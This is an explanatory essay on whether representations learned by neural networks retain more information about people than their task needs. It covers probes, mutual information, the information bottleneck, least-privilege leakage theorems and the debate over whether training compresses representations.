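# Do Representations Trained for One Task Retain More About Users Than the Task Needs?

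## What the question asks and the terms it uses

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained neural networks to classify photographs of faces as "man" or "woman". A second network could then use the numbers computed by the last layer before the output to guess the person's race and, with another collection of faces, the person's identity, more often than chance. The original networks had no labels for race or identity. Song and Shmatikov called this overlearning, meaning that a model trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise attributes outside that objective.

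The finding matters in practice because people increasingly share such numbers instead of the data. A phone can run the first part of a network and send only the resulting numbers to a company's server, since they are supposed to reveal less than the photograph would. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals have begun to share medical images in the same form. If someone can still infer race, identity or illness from the numbers, sharing them protects privacy less than it appears to.

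A more ambitious reading is that a network that holds such facts has formed a picture of the person that nobody asked for. That is a much stronger claim than "a second network can guess race from these numbers", and inferring the first from the second takes several steps.

### Encoders, representations and labels

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights adjusted in training, and passes on a new list. The list at any layer is a representation of the input, also known as an embedding. In Song and Shmatikov's face networks, the last list had 64 entries. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines a chatbot whose list has 5,120 entries at each position in the text.

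The first part of the network, the encoder E, turns an input x into a representation z = E(x), and the rest, the classifier, turns z into an answer. The split can come after any layer, so one network can produce several representations of the same photograph.

The task label is what the designers trained the network to predict, here man or woman. An incidental attribute is any other fact about the person, such as race, identity, age, mood or an illness. Whether an attribute is incidental depends on the choice of task, not on the mathematics. If Song and Shmatikov had trained their network to predict race, gender would have been incidental.

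### Probes and the majority baseline

People can't tell someone's race by looking at 64 numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a representation. They collect inputs whose attribute they already know, run each one through the trained network, and record the representation. Then they fit the probe to those recordings and test it on examples it wasn't trained on. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) specifies that the embeddings stay frozen throughout. If the network's weights could change, the network would learn the new task, and a good score wouldn't show what the representation held beforehand.

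Many probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the representation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Others are small neural networks. Song and Shmatikov's "attack" on privacy is the same procedure in a different setting. Their adversary, who has some labelled examples and can run the encoder, fits a classifier and applies it to the representation of a photograph the adversary never sees.

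A high score means that the attribute can be decoded from the representation. A low score means either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) lists four things the score depends on: the probe, the data used to fit and test it, the original model, and the data used to train that model. He also asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 should count as high or low.

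A probe's score should at least be compared with the majority baseline, the score of a classifier that ignores the input and always predicts the most common class. If nine in ten people in a test set have brown eyes, a program that always answers "brown" is right 90 per cent of the time. Guessing evenly between two eye colours would be right only half the time, so the majority baseline is a stricter standard. "Better than chance" should mean better than the majority baseline, though that is still a low bar. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score has no fixed meaning until one also knows how well simple features of the input already predict the answer and how well the full input could predict it at best.

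### Information in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, provides a better measure than accuracy of how much a representation reveals. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, start from the idea that gaining information about something means becoming less uncertain about it. Learning that an outcome of probability p has occurred gives log₂(1/p) bits of information. Each side of a fair coin has probability one half, so seeing the result gives one bit.

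Entropy is the average of that quantity over all the outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs:

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only about 0.15 bits of information because it is so likely, and tails carries about 3.32 bits. The coin's entropy is the average weighted by probability, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because the outcome is certain.

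Mutual information, written I(S; Z), is the amount by which knowing Z lowers the uncertainty about S. Suppose S is the result of a fair coin toss that a listener can't see, and Z is a friend's call of the result, which is wrong one time in ten. Before the call, the listener has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, the listener is 90 per cent sure of the result, which leaves about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits. If the friend called at random without looking at the coin, it would be zero.

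As Belinkov points out, a probe estimates this same quantity, with an attribute in place of the coin and a representation in place of the friend's call. If a probe is right 90 per cent of the time about an attribute that divides people evenly, the representation holds at least 0.53 bits about that attribute. It may hold more, since a better probe might do better. But if nine people in ten share the attribute, a 90 per cent score need not reflect any information in the representation, because guessing that everyone has the attribute gives the same score.

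### Three kinds of system

The literature on this subject mixes three kinds of system, and "more than the task needs" means something different in each.

The face network was trained on one labelled task, so the label determines which information is surplus. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023), a review of information theory in representation learning, describes how a label divides what a representation holds about its input into a part that predicts the label and a part that is superfluous. Surplus information is whatever the representation contains beyond what the best prediction of the label requires. Because this definition clearly separates needed information from surplus, it is puzzling to find race in the surplus.

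Other encoders learn without labels and are meant for general use. In a common method called self-supervised learning, developers show the encoder two altered copies of the same picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured, and train it to give them matching representations that still differ from those of other pictures. The developers do not yet know what the encoder will be used for, so information counts as surplus only once somebody picks a task. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun explain that separating relevant from irrelevant information without a label requires an assumption, usually that whatever matters later is what the two copies have in common. This assumption can fail if, for example, the pair is a video and its soundtrack, which may share enough information to identify an object but not enough to track it.

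Even where the assumption holds, it would not keep personal facts out. Two crops of one face share the person's identity, so training that rewards a match favors preserving identity, whatever the later task is. In its formal treatment, *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (2020) makes the general point that what the input shares with the training signal can include information irrelevant to the later task.

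So it is less surprising when a general-purpose encoder reveals something it wasn't trained to detect. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports a test of five such encoders for brain scans, none of them explicitly trained to tell the sexes apart. A probe predicted sex from their embeddings with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each sex) between 68 and 95 per cent on two datasets, compared with 50 per cent for guessing without the scan. This is still a privacy problem for patients, but it isn't evidence that a narrow task produced a broad representation.

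Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, are the hardest case, because it is difficult to name any fact about a writer that would never help with prediction. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows why with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles with no indication of who wrote each one. Knowing the type of author helps predict how an article continues, and the model's internal state came to reflect that type. A linear probe on the representation of the fifth token (the unit of text the model reads) identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing.

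In that experiment the task needs the author's type, so the type isn't surplus, even though it was never a label. The same is true of much of what a large language model might pick up about the age, education or opinions of whoever wrote its input. Such information is surplus only relative to a narrower job than the one the training rewarded, such as fixing the formula in a spreadsheet.

Real systems also combine these kinds. In their experiments on photographs of scenes, Song and Shmatikov started with layers already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of pictures. Any information such a network retains beyond what its task needs may come from the earlier training.

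### The argument, step by step

The route from a probe's score to a model of the user runs as follows.

1. A probe can decode the attribute from the representation.
2. The decodable information exceeds what the task needs.
3. Training on the task put the information there, or kept it.
4. The model uses the information in producing its output.
5. Therefore the model has a user model.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Decoding fails if the probe does no better than the majority baseline.

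The attribute may still be part of what the task needs. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays shared for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Having a chest tube is strongly associated with that diagnosis, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a fair guess about the tube without seeing the image. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, use the term "fundamental leakage" for what the task label alone reveals about another attribute. No useful representation can avoid it. To test whether the embeddings revealed more, He and colleagues compared patients who shared a diagnosis, and the tube was still detectable. The embeddings therefore revealed more about the tube than the diagnosis did, which the ordinary probe score could not have established.

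Surplus information in a representation may not come from training on the task. In one sense training never puts information about a person into a representation. As Garg notes, citing earlier work, no representation can carry more information about a target than its input does. Information about race, for example, was already in the photograph. Training can preserve that information, discard it or make it easier to read, and finding out which has happened requires a comparison with a network that lacked that training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made one such comparison with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They probed for the tense of the main verb, which a guesser who always chose the most common tense would get right 50 per cent of the time. Their simplest network represents each word as a list of numbers and adds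 the lists together. The probe reached 84 per cent when those lists came from earlier training on general text but 60 per cent when they started out random, so most of what it found had come from outside the task.

Even information that survives training may go unused. Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. The probe recovered tense from the simplest of these networks with 82 per cent accuracy, the same as for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Because a probe is trained separately from the network it reads, its success does not show whether the rest of the network uses what the probe found. To find out, researchers have to intervene by changing the network's internal state and observing the output. This is called steering when they push the state along a chosen direction.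 Andreas did something similar with the toy encyclopedia. Setting the model's initial state to the average for one type of author made it write that type of author's statements 89 per cent of the time.

The conclusion depends on what counts as a user model. A speech recogniser might adjust its reading of vowels to the pitch of a voice, and so use a fact about the speaker, without having anything we would call a model of the speaker. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the user model as the set of inferences a language model makes about its user during their interaction. The fifth step needs a stricter definition, under which a user model is an internal state that represents what the system takes its user to be like and shapes what the system does. The person in the data must also be the user, so a representation of the patient in an X-ray doesn't count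 when the user is the radiologist, nor does a representation of an encyclopedia article's author when the user is a reader.

A chatbot comes closest to meeting these conditions, since the same person writes the input and gets the answer. Chen and colleagues state that the chatbot they studied has a user model. They decoded age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its internal state, then shifted that state and found that its answers changed to match. Their experiment provides evidence on both whether user information can be decoded and whether the chatbot uses it, but leaves open how much the probes found beyond what the users' own words revealed.

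## How much information a task needs

We can call a fact about a person surplus only if we know how much of the input the task needs. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argued in *The information bottleneck method* that the label determines which information in the input is relevant. If a speech recording is labeled with its transcript, the relevant information is whatever helps to tell the words apart, and the transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave. A different part of the same recording is relevant if the label is the speaker's identity.

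We can calculate everything exactly in a small artificial case. The input X consists of two independent fair coin tosses, a and b, each written as 0 or 1. The label Y is a copy of a that is wrong one time in ten, and b has no influence on it. For example, a could represent whether a face in a photograph is smiling, Y a fallible annotator's label, and b a visible sign of an illness unrelated to smiling. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, works through the same case with any number of irrelevant bits instead of one.

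### Sufficient and minimal representations

The whole input X gives 0.531 bits of information about the label Y, as much as the friend who miscalls one coin toss in ten gives about the toss. No representation Z of the input can hold more information about the label, and Z is sufficient if it holds the same amount, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a sufficient representation minimal if it holds the least information about the input, I(X;Z), of any sufficient representation.

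Z = a is both sufficient and minimal. It holds 1 bit of information about X and 0.531 bits about Y. Z = (a, b) is also sufficient, but it holds 2 bits about X, one more than the task needs.

Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, because an untouched copy of the photograph always meets it. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on how groups of neurons represent probabilities, gives the example of the eye's light-sensitive cells. These cells preserve the input, so a test for sufficiency alone can't distinguish them from brain areas that have computed the answer.

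Minimality concerns how much information a representation contains, and Achille and Soatto note that a minimal representation may still be a long list of numbers. For example, copying a one-bit value 64 times gives 64 numbers that together contain only one bit of information. The length of an embedding therefore doesn't tell us how much it retains about a person.

Armstrong shows that the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the possible labels are always sufficient for a task. For a classifier that labels photographs as men or women, that is one number per photograph. The answer "woman" alone usually isn't enough, because it erases the difference between a photograph that is 55 per cent likely to have that label and one that is 99 per cent likely to. It is enough only when all photographs with the same answer also have the same probability, as in the two-bit case, where the probability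 of the likelier label is always 0.9. So a task usually needs some record of how clear-cut each case is, as well as the answer.

### The information bottleneck objective

Tishby and colleagues combined the two requirements into one quantity for an encoder to minimise:

I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y)

X is the input, Z the representation and Y the task label. The first term is the information that the representation holds about the input, which counts as a cost. The second is the information it holds about the label, which counts as a benefit. The number β, zero or greater, sets the exchange rate between them. At β = 0 the benefit counts for nothing, and the best encoder gives every input the same representation. The larger β is, the more detail is worth keeping. (Achille and Soatto attach β to the other term, as do Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic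 scenarios*, so in their papers small values favour detail.)

In the two-bit case the objective comes out as follows, with lower scores better.

| Representation Z | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score at β = 2 | Score at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, with 5 per cent errors | 0.714 | 0.416 | −0.12 | −3.44 |
| a | 1 | 0.531 | −0.06 | −4.31 |
| (a, b) | 2 | 0.531 | 0.94 | −3.31 |

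A slightly garbled copy of a scores better than an exact one at β = 2, because the saving outweighs the loss, but worse at β = 10. For every β, (a, b) scores exactly one bit worse than a alone.

Armstrong proves a general version of this. If an encoder uses b, replacing the real b with a fresh coin toss leaves the representation just as informative about the label and reduces the information it holds about the input by exactly the amount devoted to b. So no optimal representation retains b at any value of β. An encoder that scores within a tenth of a bit of the best possible score can devote at most a tenth of a bit to irrelevant detail.

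This idea is attractive for privacy because nobody has to name b in advance. Achille and Soatto call a variable a nuisance if it affects the input but is statistically independent of the label, as b is. They prove that a sufficient representation holds at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. For Z = (a, b), this limit is 1.469 bits, and the representation holds 1 bit about b. For Z = a, the limit is 0.469 bits, and the representation holds none. Reducing I(X;Z) while keeping the representation sufficient lowers the limit for every nuisance.

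But independence is a strict condition. The chest tube in the X-rays that He and colleagues studied is not a nuisance in this sense, because it is associated with the diagnosis. Sex is not a nuisance either when the label is "wearing heavy makeup".

The objective also describes an ideal. Ordinary training rewards accurate prediction, which corresponds to the second term. Whether it also reduces the first term is an empirical question.

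### Beyond the prediction or beyond the label

There are two ways to measure surplus information, and they give different results whenever labels are uncertain. So far, surplus has meant whatever information goes beyond the best prediction of the label. By that definition, Z = a has no surplus.

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) measures the excess as I(X;Z|Y), the information that the representation holds about the input for someone who already knows the label. This equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), so for Z = a it is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits. The excess arises because the annotator is sometimes wrong, so someone who knows only the label can't be sure whether the face is smiling, and Z = a removes that uncertainty.

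Fischer's ideal is a representation Z for which I(X;Y), I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are all equal. It is fully attainable only if the input X determines the label Y. Fischer considers this nearly true of many training sets, since common image datasets give each distinct image a single label. When labels are uncertain, even a perfect encoder has to keep some information about the input that the label does not contain.

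### The least-privilege principle

Under the least-privilege principle, a computer security rule from 1975, every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. Several researchers had suggested applying it to representations, so that a phone would send a company the numbers that serve the task "and nothing else". Stadler and colleagues turned this suggestion into a definition in which each privilege is the ability to learn the value of some attribute.

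Their first version forbids the representation from improving anyone's guess about any attribute except the label. This is too strict to be useful, because an attribute that almost always coincides with the label counts as a different attribute, and a useful representation is bound to reveal it. The second version therefore allows for fundamental leakage, which they measure as the success rate of the best possible guesser who sees only the label. A representation satisfies the principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

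Pr[guessing S correctly from Z and Y] / Pr[guessing S correctly from Y alone] ≤ 2^γ

With γ = 0 the representation adds nothing to anyone's guess. With γ = 1 it may at most double the success rate.

The largest such gain over all attributes is called maximal leakage, a measure from Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. They wanted a guarantee about guessing that holds even when designers don't know which secret an eavesdropper is after. Mutual information can rank two leaks wrongly by that standard. In one of their examples, which comes from earlier work by Smith, the secret is a random string of, say, 64 bits. One channel reveals the whole string if, read as a number, it is divisible by eight, and otherwise almost nothing, so an eavesdropper learns the complete secret one time in eight. A second channel always reveals the first nine bits, which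 leaves a 1 in 2^55 chance of guessing the rest. Yet the second channel has the higher mutual information, at 9 bits compared with about 8.2 for the first.

Protecting every attribute is much harder than protecting one that the designer has named. In *Bottleneck Problems*, Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) review a method for a single named attribute, the privacy funnel, which preserves as much as possible about the input while revealing as little as possible about that attribute. Their examples of what a user might want to hide are location and emotion. The two-bit case is easy if the named attribute is b, because Z = a preserves everything useful for the label and reveals nothing about b.

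### The theorem and what it guarantees

Stadler and colleagues prove that the general version cannot be achieved. Their main assumption is that every label has a probability above zero for every input. For example, even a face with a broad smile must have some chance of being labeled "not smiling". They consider this realistic for subjective labels such as emotions and facial attributes.

Under that assumption, a representation that satisfies the principle with parameter γ can't have a utility greater than γ (their Theorem 2). Utility can be either the mutual information I(Z;Y) or the logarithm of the gain in accuracy over the majority baseline. So the worst-case leakage is always at least as large as the utility.

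The proof depends on what a label can rule out. If every label is possible for every input, then learning the label never eliminates an input altogether. It makes some inputs less likely, but maximal leakage depends only on which inputs remain possible. Knowing the label therefore doesn't reduce the worst case, which is

log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x)

Here P(z|x) is the probability that the encoder gives input x the representation z. The quantity is the sum, over all possible representations, of the highest such probability for any input. It covers guesses about anything the representation depends on, including the label, so utility can't exceed it.

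In the two-bit case with Z = a, a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the utility is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits. The representation can be 0 or 1, and each value occurs with probability 1 for some input, so the worst-case leakage is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, which is consistent with the theorem.

For an attribute to leak that one bit, the rate of guessing it correctly must double. We can construct such an attribute by giving each person a number from one to ten. The number is ten if the annotator's verdict is wrong, and is drawn at random from one to nine if the verdict is right. Someone who knows only the verdict finds all ten numbers equally likely and guesses correctly one time in ten. Someone who also knows a can tell whether the verdict is wrong. One time in ten it is wrong, and the number must be ten. Otherwise, nine possibilities are left.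 The success rate is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, exactly double the rate without a.

This number is mostly a random draw, plus a mark showing that the annotator made a mistake, so it is hardly a fact about the person. It counts as an attribute because the definition lets an attribute depend on the label as well as on the input. Meanwhile, Z = a reveals nothing about b, the illness. A guesser is right half the time with or without the representation.

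The leakage is much smaller if we consider only attributes that depend on a and b, and not on the annotator's error. Someone who knows only Y can treat it as a, which is correct nine times in ten, so their chance of guessing such an attribute is always at least nine-tenths that of someone who knows a. Seeing the representation can therefore raise the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or 0.152 bits, far below the utility of 0.848 bits. In this example, the theorem's guarantee relies entirely on attributes that partly record the labelling error.

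So the theorem guarantees that a useful representation leaks some attribute, in a broad sense of "attribute", but not that it leaks identity, mood or health. We need experiments on each of those attributes to find out whether it leaks.

The exception is when the label is a deterministic function of the input. The encoder can then compute the label and output only that, which gives full utility and reveals nothing beyond the label. In the two-bit case, Z = a would do this if the annotator never made mistakes. But if the annotator made one mistake in a thousand, the worst-case leakage would return to a full bit. The attribute that produces this leakage would have a thousand equally likely values, and the rate of guessing it correctly would rise from 0.001 to 0.002. Fischer's measure, which is an average rather than a worst case, would be only about 0.011 bits. The worst-case leakage therefore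 depends heavily on whether the labels are treated as certain or almost certain, though the two may be nearly indistinguishable in practice.

The theorem rules out least privilege as an alternative to differential privacy with less loss of utility, which some researchers had proposed. Differential privacy is a family of methods that add randomness so that an output reveals little about any one record. Stadler and colleagues show that a representation satisfying the local form of differential privacy also satisfies the least-privilege principle, and that the same limit on utility applies to both.

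### Experiments on photographs of faces

Experiments in the same paper give more direct evidence about people. Stadler and colleagues used LFWA+, a collection of 13,143 face photographs with many yes-or-no labels. They chose twelve labels, including smiling, attractive, male, white, oval face, pale skin and heavy makeup, because they expected these to be subjective enough to satisfy the assumption. In each experiment, one label was the task and another was the attribute an adversary tries to guess. They trained a small image network on the task and used its last layer before the output as the representation.

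They set aside a fifth of the photographs for two adversaries. The label-only adversary sees the task label and guesses the attribute value that occurs more often with it. Its success rate estimates the fundamental leakage. The features adversary also sees the representation, and trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to guess the attribute. The difference between their success rates estimates how much the representation reveals beyond the label. The results are averages over five repetitions.

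Fundamental leakage alone revealed things users might not expect. The labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so a person who agrees to have a photograph rated for attractiveness also gives away a little about their sex.

The representations revealed more, and for each of the twelve tasks, the features adversary's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the network's utility for its own task. The network trained to detect smiling helped the adversary guess whether a person was white, and the one trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender. The heavy-makeup network helped with pale skin and attractiveness but did little for the other attributes. The leakage was uneven, and the task did not determine it in any obvious way.

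These results go beyond the theorem, which shows only that some conceivable attribute leaks and gives no reason to expect it to be one of the eleven tested. The results describe only the networks and faces studied.

The comparison with utility shows less than it seems to, because both quantities measure improvement over a baseline guess, and the room for improvement depends on how evenly a label divides people. If nine faces in ten share the task label, even a perfect classifier has a utility of only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits, while the gain for an attribute that divides people evenly could be a full bit. The gain for an attribute may therefore exceed the task's utility partly because the task label was uneven. This problem doesn't affect the simpler finding that the features adversary beats the label-only adversary.

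The label-only adversary has the label "smiling" or "not smiling" for each face, but not how clear the smile is, which the task needs. If broad smiles are more common in one group than in another, a representation containing only the probability of "smiling" would reveal more about a person's group than the label does. Some of the measured leakage may therefore be information that the best prediction requires. A stricter comparison would also give the label-only adversary the network's predicted probability.

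Stadler and colleagues then tried censoring, which means training the network so that a chosen attribute is hard to guess from the network's representation. For each task they censored the attribute that had leaked most. Its leakage fell, but in every experiment at least one other attribute's leakage still exceeded the task's utility, and some attributes leaked more than before. Censoring can therefore protect an attribute chosen in advance while leaving others exposed.

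The pattern also held for hospital discharge records from Texas, for a larger image network, and for earlier layers, which leaked slightly but not significantly more. A test on census-type data used a different censoring method, meant to produce representations that predicted income without revealing other facts. For two of the four attributes tested (age, education, race and sex), the adversary's gain still exceeded the network's utility.

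Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the assumption about labels and on the measure of leakage. They leave open whether a better balance is possible when some labels are impossible for some inputs. They also suggest considering only attributes that someone could identify efficiently. This would exclude contrived attributes, but it would need different mathematics and would give up the promise to reveal "nothing else". Their measure is lenient in one respect, though, because it averages the adversary's success over the population and could miss serious exposure of a few people. Even a representation that fully satisfied the principle could do harm through fundamental leakage.

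## Whether training discards what the task does not need

In the two-bit example, the best encoder keeps a (whether the face is smiling) and drops b (the sign of an illness). In the 2010s, some researchers believed that ordinary training would drop b too, although it rewards only accurate predictions. If they were right, training should have been removing the race information that Song and Shmatikov found in their face networks.

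The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A network that predicts well on new examples has representations that are close to minimal.
2. Ordinary training moves networks towards such representations.
3. Therefore, facts about a person that the task does not need fade from the representation during training.

### The case for compression

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) argued for the first premise in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. A detail that happens to correlate with the label in a limited training sample may not correlate with it elsewhere, and a representation that holds more detail can pick up more of these coincidences. They used a bound on how far an estimate from the sample can exceed the true information a representation holds about the label. The bound grows in proportion to K/√n, where n is the number of training examples and K is roughly 2 to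 the power of I(X;Z). One surplus bit doubles K, so restoring the same guarantee takes four times as many examples. They concluded that a network must compress its input to generalise, which means to perform well on examples outside the training data.

A bound of this kind only limits how badly a network can do, so a network with a large K may still do well. Tishby and Zaslavsky also conceded that there was no reason to expect existing training methods to reach the optimum, though they believed that successive layers moved toward it.

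Evidence for the second premise came two years later in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to give a yes-or-no label to 4,096 patterns, each a string of 12 zeros and ones. The label depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so at most 6 of a pattern's 12 bits of information could matter. The networks had up to seven hidden layers (the layers between input and output), which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. To estimate the information in a layer, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. They repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points.

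In a short first phase of training, the layers gained information about the label, and in a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Once a network makes few errors, different batches mostly push the weights in different directions, so the weights drift at random. The researchers argued that this drift removes any detail that isn't needed to keep the errors low.

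Image classifiers also offer support for the idea that training discards what the task does not need. If training continues after a classifier labels every training photograph correctly, the last-layer representations of each class tend to cluster around their average. Researchers call this neural collapse. If every photograph labelled "woman" produced the same 64 numbers, a probe using those numbers could predict whether a woman was black or white no better than it could from the label alone.

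### Objections and replies

The usual training objective contains no compression term, so if training compresses at all, it does so as a side effect. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Cross-entropy depends only on the network's output, so two networks that output the same probabilities get the same score, even if one of them carries b through every layer and multiplies it by zero at the end.

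In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues traced the side effect to the fixed function that each neuron in the 2017 networks applied to the sum of its weighted inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with tanh and saw the same two phases. They then switched to ReLU, a far more common function in practice, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared, and the estimated information about the input rose throughout training. They found a similar contrast in larger networks that read handwritten digits.

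A single neuron with output tanh(wx), where x is the input and w the weight, shows why. When w is close to zero, so are the outputs, and they fall into only a few bins. As training increases w, the outputs at first spread over more bins, and the estimated information rises. As w grows further, most outputs pile up close to −1 or 1, and the binned output holds only about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so although half the inputs give zero, the outputs for the other half keep spreading over more bins as w grows.

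Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on all the data at every step, which removes the randomness of sampling batches. The tanh networks compressed as much as they had with random batches, so random drift was not the main cause of the compression. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and others compressed but did not generalise well, which also counts against the first premise.

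But their paper also contains some of the best evidence that training discards what the task does not need. In one experiment, only some parts of the input were relevant to the task. The hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant parts even as their total information about the input rose. This happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase. For privacy, the loss of specific information matters more than the total, because a network trained on faces could represent photographs in more and more detail and still lose the signs of an illness.

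In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) found something similar with ReLU. They generated each input, a list of 500 numbers, from a hidden code of 100 numbers. The label was the sign of the first number in the code, so the task did not need the other 99. Every hidden layer lost information about the input during training, apart from an occasional short rise at the start, and the network labelled 99.1 per cent of new examples correctly. To keep the calculation manageable, they let training change only some properties of most layers' weights, so these were not quite ordinary networks. They found no clear link between compression and generalisation either. In another experiment, a linear network gained information about its input throughout training and still predicted well.

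So ReLU networks can discard irrelevant detail, at least when it is clear-cut and large, but this isn't a general law. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed twenty studies of compression. Five found none and nine gave inconsistent results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression, but Geiger notes that its timing in training depended on the starting weights. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one, and concludes that representations do not seem to need to be minimal.

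### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement has a simple source. In an ordinary network, the quantity that everyone was trying to measure hardly ever changes.

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same representation. If different inputs also produce different representations, the representation identifies the input and holds all the information about it. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that this is the normal case for functions like tanh, because randomly chosen weights have zero probability of giving two inputs the same representation. For the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 experiment, I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the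 estimates approached 12 bits and the apparent compression disappeared.

Geiger finds that most networks represent every example in a dataset differently, even though ReLU can merge inputs by turning every negative total into zero. Geiger also finds that the convolutional layers of image networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, seem to keep examples distinct at every stage of training.

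The two-bit example shows how an estimate can fall while the true value stays the same. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, a and w·b, and training shrinks w from 1 to 0.001. The second number is then either 0 or 0.001. Anyone who can read it precisely still learns b, so the representation holds 2 bits throughout. But each of the 30 bins between −1 and 1 is about 0.067 wide, so 0 and 0.001 fall into the same bin and the estimate drops from 2 bits to 1. With bins narrower than 0.001, the estimate would have stayed at 2. The researcher chooses the bins, and they correspond to nothing inside the network.

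To find out what the earlier experiments had measured, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. In a network that reads handwritten digits, a small amount of noise barely affected the number of errors (51 on average, compared with 50 without noise). In some of the noisy networks, information about the input fell during training because representations of the same class moved closer together, until the noise made them hard to tell apart. Deterministic networks formed the same clusters, and the binned estimates in the earlier experiments had been tracking this clustering.

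Training does cluster the representations of people who share a label. This helps privacy up to a point, because rounding or noise hides the smaller differences between those people more easily, but the differences remain. Even in neural collapse, the extreme case, representations tend toward their class average without exactly equalling it. Neural collapse also describes the training photographs, whereas the people whose privacy is at stake are often new to the network, and the representations of their photographs need not be as close to a class average.

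Language models fit the same pattern. A 2025 result shows that they map different prompts to different hidden states, which are the representations at a model's inner layers. In principle, then, the hidden state identifies the whole prompt, including any illness the user mentions. Taken literally, this means the model retains everything in the prompt, which is more than most tasks need. But the same would be true of a model with random weights, and the result doesn't show whether anyone could find the illness without knowing where to look. To measure that, we need to take into account who is trying to read the hidden state.

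### Usable information

Xu and colleagues proposed one in 2020. Usable information, which they call V-information, is the information that a decoder of a stated kind can extract. First choose a family V of allowed decoders, such as all linear probes. The usable information that a representation Z holds about an attribute S is

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z)

H_V(S|Z) is the lowest average of log₂(1/p) that any decoder in the family V can achieve, where p is the probability the decoder gives to the true value of S after seeing Z. H_V(S) is the same quantity for decoders that do not see Z. Usable information is H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z), which measures, in bits, how much the representation helps decoders in V predict S. If V includes every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

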